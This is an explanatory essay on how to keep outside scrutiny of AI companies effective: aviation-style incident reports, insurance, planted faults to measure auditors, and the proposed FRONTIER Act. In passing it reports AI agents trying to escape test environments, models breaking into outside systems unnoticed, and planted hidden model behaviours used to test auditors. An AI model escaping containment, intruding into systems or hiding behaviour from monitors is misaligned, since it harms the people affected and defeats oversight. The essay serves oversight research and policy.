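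Aviation has an inexpensive way to learn from problems that didn't lead to accidents. American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses and their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA usually waives the penalty for people who break a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days, but not if a crime or an accident was involved.

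The system has collected more than two million reports since 1976. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so investigators have plenty to study even in a year without an airliner crash, and the FAA's funding doesn't depend on the number of crashes. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and air traffic control also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

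Even this system began with a disaster. In 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident, and United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could collect cases in which an agent tried to leave its test environment and failed. But voluntary reports can't show how common such cases are. If reports fell by half, the agents might be behaving better, or engineers might have stopped reporting. Pilots gain personal protection by reporting, but an AI company that reports an embarrassing near miss mainly gets bad publicity. Confidentiality would limit the bad publicity, but it would also keep journalists and other outsiders from using the reports.

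### Making somebody else bear the loss

An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to look for the problem first. Suppose an insurer covers the $10 million that courts made the company pay in the earlier example. With a base rate of 5%, the insurer expects to pay $500,000 per case. If a $400,000 inspection would find the problem in time to fix it, the insurer saves money by paying for the inspection, and nobody has to offer a reward.

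The insurer stops searching when the base rate falls below 4% (0.4/10). That is much better than the original investigator's threshold of 16%, but well above the 0.8% below which a search is no longer worthwhile for the public. If courts made the company pay for all the harm, the insurer's threshold would also be 0.8%. How well insurance works in quiet periods therefore depends largely on how much of the harm the law makes the company pay for.

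Boiler insurance is the classic example. Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurer founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it covered, and boiler insurers still do this. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example, because insurers have often relied on questionnaires instead of examining a customer's systems. Boilers also fail in ways that engineers understand well, and the loss is usually small enough for an insurer to pay.

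LawAI wants AI companies to carry mandatory liability insurance instead of hiring licensed verifiers. It argues that a verifier has a reason to be lenient because the developer selects and pays it, whereas an insurer that was too lenient about risk would eventually lose its own money.

Supporters of licensed verifiers expect insurance to come later. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that insurers can't enter the market yet because they have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risks. Both positions may be partly right. An insurer could hire its own inspectors, as boiler insurers did, but it would need to know what they should look for.

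Insurers also become less careful in quiet periods. After several years with few claims, they compete harder for customers, premiums fall, and some insurers accept risks they would once have refused. An insurer could then win business by asking AI companies fewer questions. And no insurer could pay for the largest disasters that people fear from AI. If a policy covers at most $1 billion, the insurer has no more reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster than a $1 billion one.

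Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on these requests, and to require explicit coverage of those risks from the leading companies they buy from.

### Planting faults for investigators to find

One way to pay investigators only when they search is to plant known faults for them to find. Suppose someone plants a fault in half of the cases, chosen at random, and pays $550,000 to an investigator who finds one. This adds an average of $275,000 to the payment for each search, the same as the retainer, but an investigator who doesn't search finds no planted faults and earns nothing.

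Planted faults also let investigators measure their detection rate. If they examine 40 cases, 20 of which contain a planted fault, and find 12 of those faults, their detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 39% to 78%. At a detection rate of 60%, 30 reviews that find no problems would put an upper limit of about 17% on the rate of real problems, by the rule of three. Without planted faults, investigators would have to base this limit on a guessed detection rate.

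An investigator who finds only 60% of faults would lose money under this scheme, earning $240,000 on a search that costs $400,000. The payment for each planted fault would have to rise to about $1.1 million for that investigator to break even. If better investigators exist, a funder might prefer to keep the lower payment and attract them instead.

Airports do something similar with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the software tells them whether the threat was fake and records whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see far more weapons on screen than passengers carry, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare targets.

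Planting fake images in luggage scans tests only one part of a checkpoint. In 2015, news organizations reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of those attempts involved body scanners or pat-downs, which planted images can't test. A screener might catch 90% of the planted images at a checkpoint that still lets most undercover testers through.

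Planting faults at an AI company would be harder. The tester could train a hidden behavior into a copy of a model, as *AuditBench* did, or add a false record of a disabled monitor to internal logs. Either would probably require the company's help, and an employee who knew about the planted fault could warn the investigators. A false record might also mislead the company's own safety staff, so someone would have to keep an exact list of the planted faults.

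Planted faults have to resemble real ones. People can plant only the kinds of problem they have thought of, so a 60% detection rate for planted deception is weak evidence of how well investigators would detect a form of deception that nobody has imagined. Finding a planted fault may also make investigators relax. Radiologists who have found one abnormality in a scan sometimes miss a second, and an investigator who has just earned $550,000 might do the same. Telling investigators immediately that a fault was planted, and requiring them to continue, would reduce this risk.

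Planting faults for outside evaluators to find is one of the few ways to reward findings that doesn't weaken in quiet periods, because the funder decides how many faults there are, however much companies improve. No AI company appears to be subject to such a scheme.

### What the law already requires

California's SB-53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Companies have to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

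A further bill in New York's Assembly, published on the State Senate's website, would add outside checks on whether large developers follow their own frameworks. It defines a verifier as someone the developer retains or otherwise engages, so the company would again choose who examines it. Illinois already has a law requiring yearly outside audits from 2028.

Two states have tried to encourage verification without requiring it. Connecticut's pilot program allows up to five verification organizations, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability, according to LawAI. A California bill, SB 813, would have given certified developers a shield from some lawsuits, but it failed. California's September law on approving verifiers is also voluntary. A company may see little reason to buy a certificate in quiet years, when it expects few lawsuits.

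The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can also examine a model directly. Draft rules would give its evaluators access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers that run it, along with every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this because testing through an API can't reveal some risks, and because clear rules would make long court battles over access less likely.

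On paper, these powers are stronger than anything METR has at Anthropic, since a company can't withdraw access that the law guarantees. But the Commission decides whether to use them, and it is most likely to do so when it lacks information or when its scientific advisers have warned it of a risk, so it could go through a long quiet period without examining any models.

interface's *Position Statement* makes the case for requiring external assessments of general-purpose AI models. It points out that very large online platforms in the EU already face outside scrutiny every year under the Digital Services Act, and that even syringes and boilers need third-party assessment. The comparison is fair as an argument for checking AI models, but assessors have had much longer to learn how boilers fail. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026)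 warns that it is still very difficult to design AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require regular outside scrutiny of the largest AI companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote and wanted to add rules on containing AI models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

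The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its audit duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier that judges whether its safety measures are good enough |

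The licensed verifiers would have to report at least every six months, even if nothing had gone wrong. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier June draft that would have required large developers to undergo twice-yearly audits by these verifiers. The July version requires these audits only for very large developers.

Each report would go to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes before an official saw it. Verifiers would have a right to unredacted records and staff interviews. A company that refused could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. A 30-day refusal might cost $30 million, which would probably persuade a company to hand over ordinary records, but perhaps not evidence that could cost it billions.

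The bill also defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It counts a risk as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons, crimes such as cyberattacks, or loss of control. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model passes, because both the benefits and the risk are hard to measure. Smaller or slower harms, such as a chatbot encouraging delusions in many separate users, would mostly fall outside the verifiers' work.

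### Whether the verifiers would stay careful

A verifier could lose its license if an AI model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. It could keep the license by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the company had failed to act. This gives verifiers a good reason to report every serious weakness they know about. But a license is at risk only if somebody discovers the failure, which is less likely in a quiet period. Credit ratings had the same problem in the economic model of booms.

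The bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except when their willful misconduct, proven by clear and convincing evidence, caused a death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organizations might agree to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But the immunity removes the risk of financial loss that would make an insurer careful under LawAI's proposal.

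Under the bill, the government could order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an earlier result. If it ordered these at random, they could work like the repeat checks in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't set a minimum number of repeats, so an official who saw no problems could stop ordering them.

The companies would choose and pay their verifiers. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill forbids financial ties between the company and the auditor, as well as payments that depend on the result. Later regulations would set the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers. These measures prevent a company from openly buying a favorable report, but the company could still replace a strict verifier with a more lenient one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent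 and whether there were enough of them.

The bill also requires companies to pay fees, but only to cover the cost of a public register of developers. Congress could turn this into a levy by raising the fees and letting the government assign the verifiers. A verifier's income would then depend less on the company's opinion of the verifier's work.

### Supporters and critics of the bill

Freedman and Hadfield support the bill because the public learned about the summer's hacking incidents only when companies chose to reveal them. Their argument is strongest for Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside systems months before anyone noticed, and weaker for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already detected the attack itself. Freedman runs Fathom, which has promoted this kind of verification, and Hadfield developed the theory behind it.

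CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI also supports mandatory audits. A year earlier, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group that includes OpenAI, had said companies could use outside assessments "where appropriate". OpenAI may have changed its mind after the attack, or it may prefer one federal law to several state ones.

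In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, AVERI's policy director, Nat Purser, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but asked for further improvements. AVERI promotes the auditing of AI companies, so the bill would advance its cause. The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group had criticized that draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

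Germer (2026) objects in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Such records would be particularly useful after a quiet period. If outsiders stopped looking for two years, complete logs would let them check what they had missed. The bill would make companies keep verifiers' reports and supporting material for at least five years, but those are not a full record of what their models did.

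The bill could also remove existing protections. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could no longer set their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for advanced AI. The summary lists the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Illinois's yearly audits would be replaced by a federal system that a later Congress could weaken nationwide.

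*Congress moves at tech pace* also points out that nothing in the bill ties the ban on state rules to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states might still be unable to enforce their own. Adding one sentence to the bill could fix this by ending the ban if the federal duties no longer applied.

Another weakness is that the bill lets the government raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. If companies learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some could fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

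### An auditor of auditors

The FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce oversee verifiers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving that job to a nonprofit counterpart of the PCAOB. It would write its own standards, subject to final government approval. They hope this would combine public authority with the speed of a private organization.

They also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public studies of how good the audits are. These studies could continue even if the nonprofit lost political support, but companies would have little reason to fund research that embarrassed their own auditors.

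Either body could plant faults and order repeat audits, because it would have authority over the auditors without depending on any one AI company for fees. To keep this work going in quiet years, the law would need to require a minimum number of tests and provide funding that officials couldn't easily cut. Brundage and colleagues' plan would still be vulnerable to the political pressure that weakened the PCAOB. The under secretary could be even more exposed, since the Secretary of Commerce would make the appointment.
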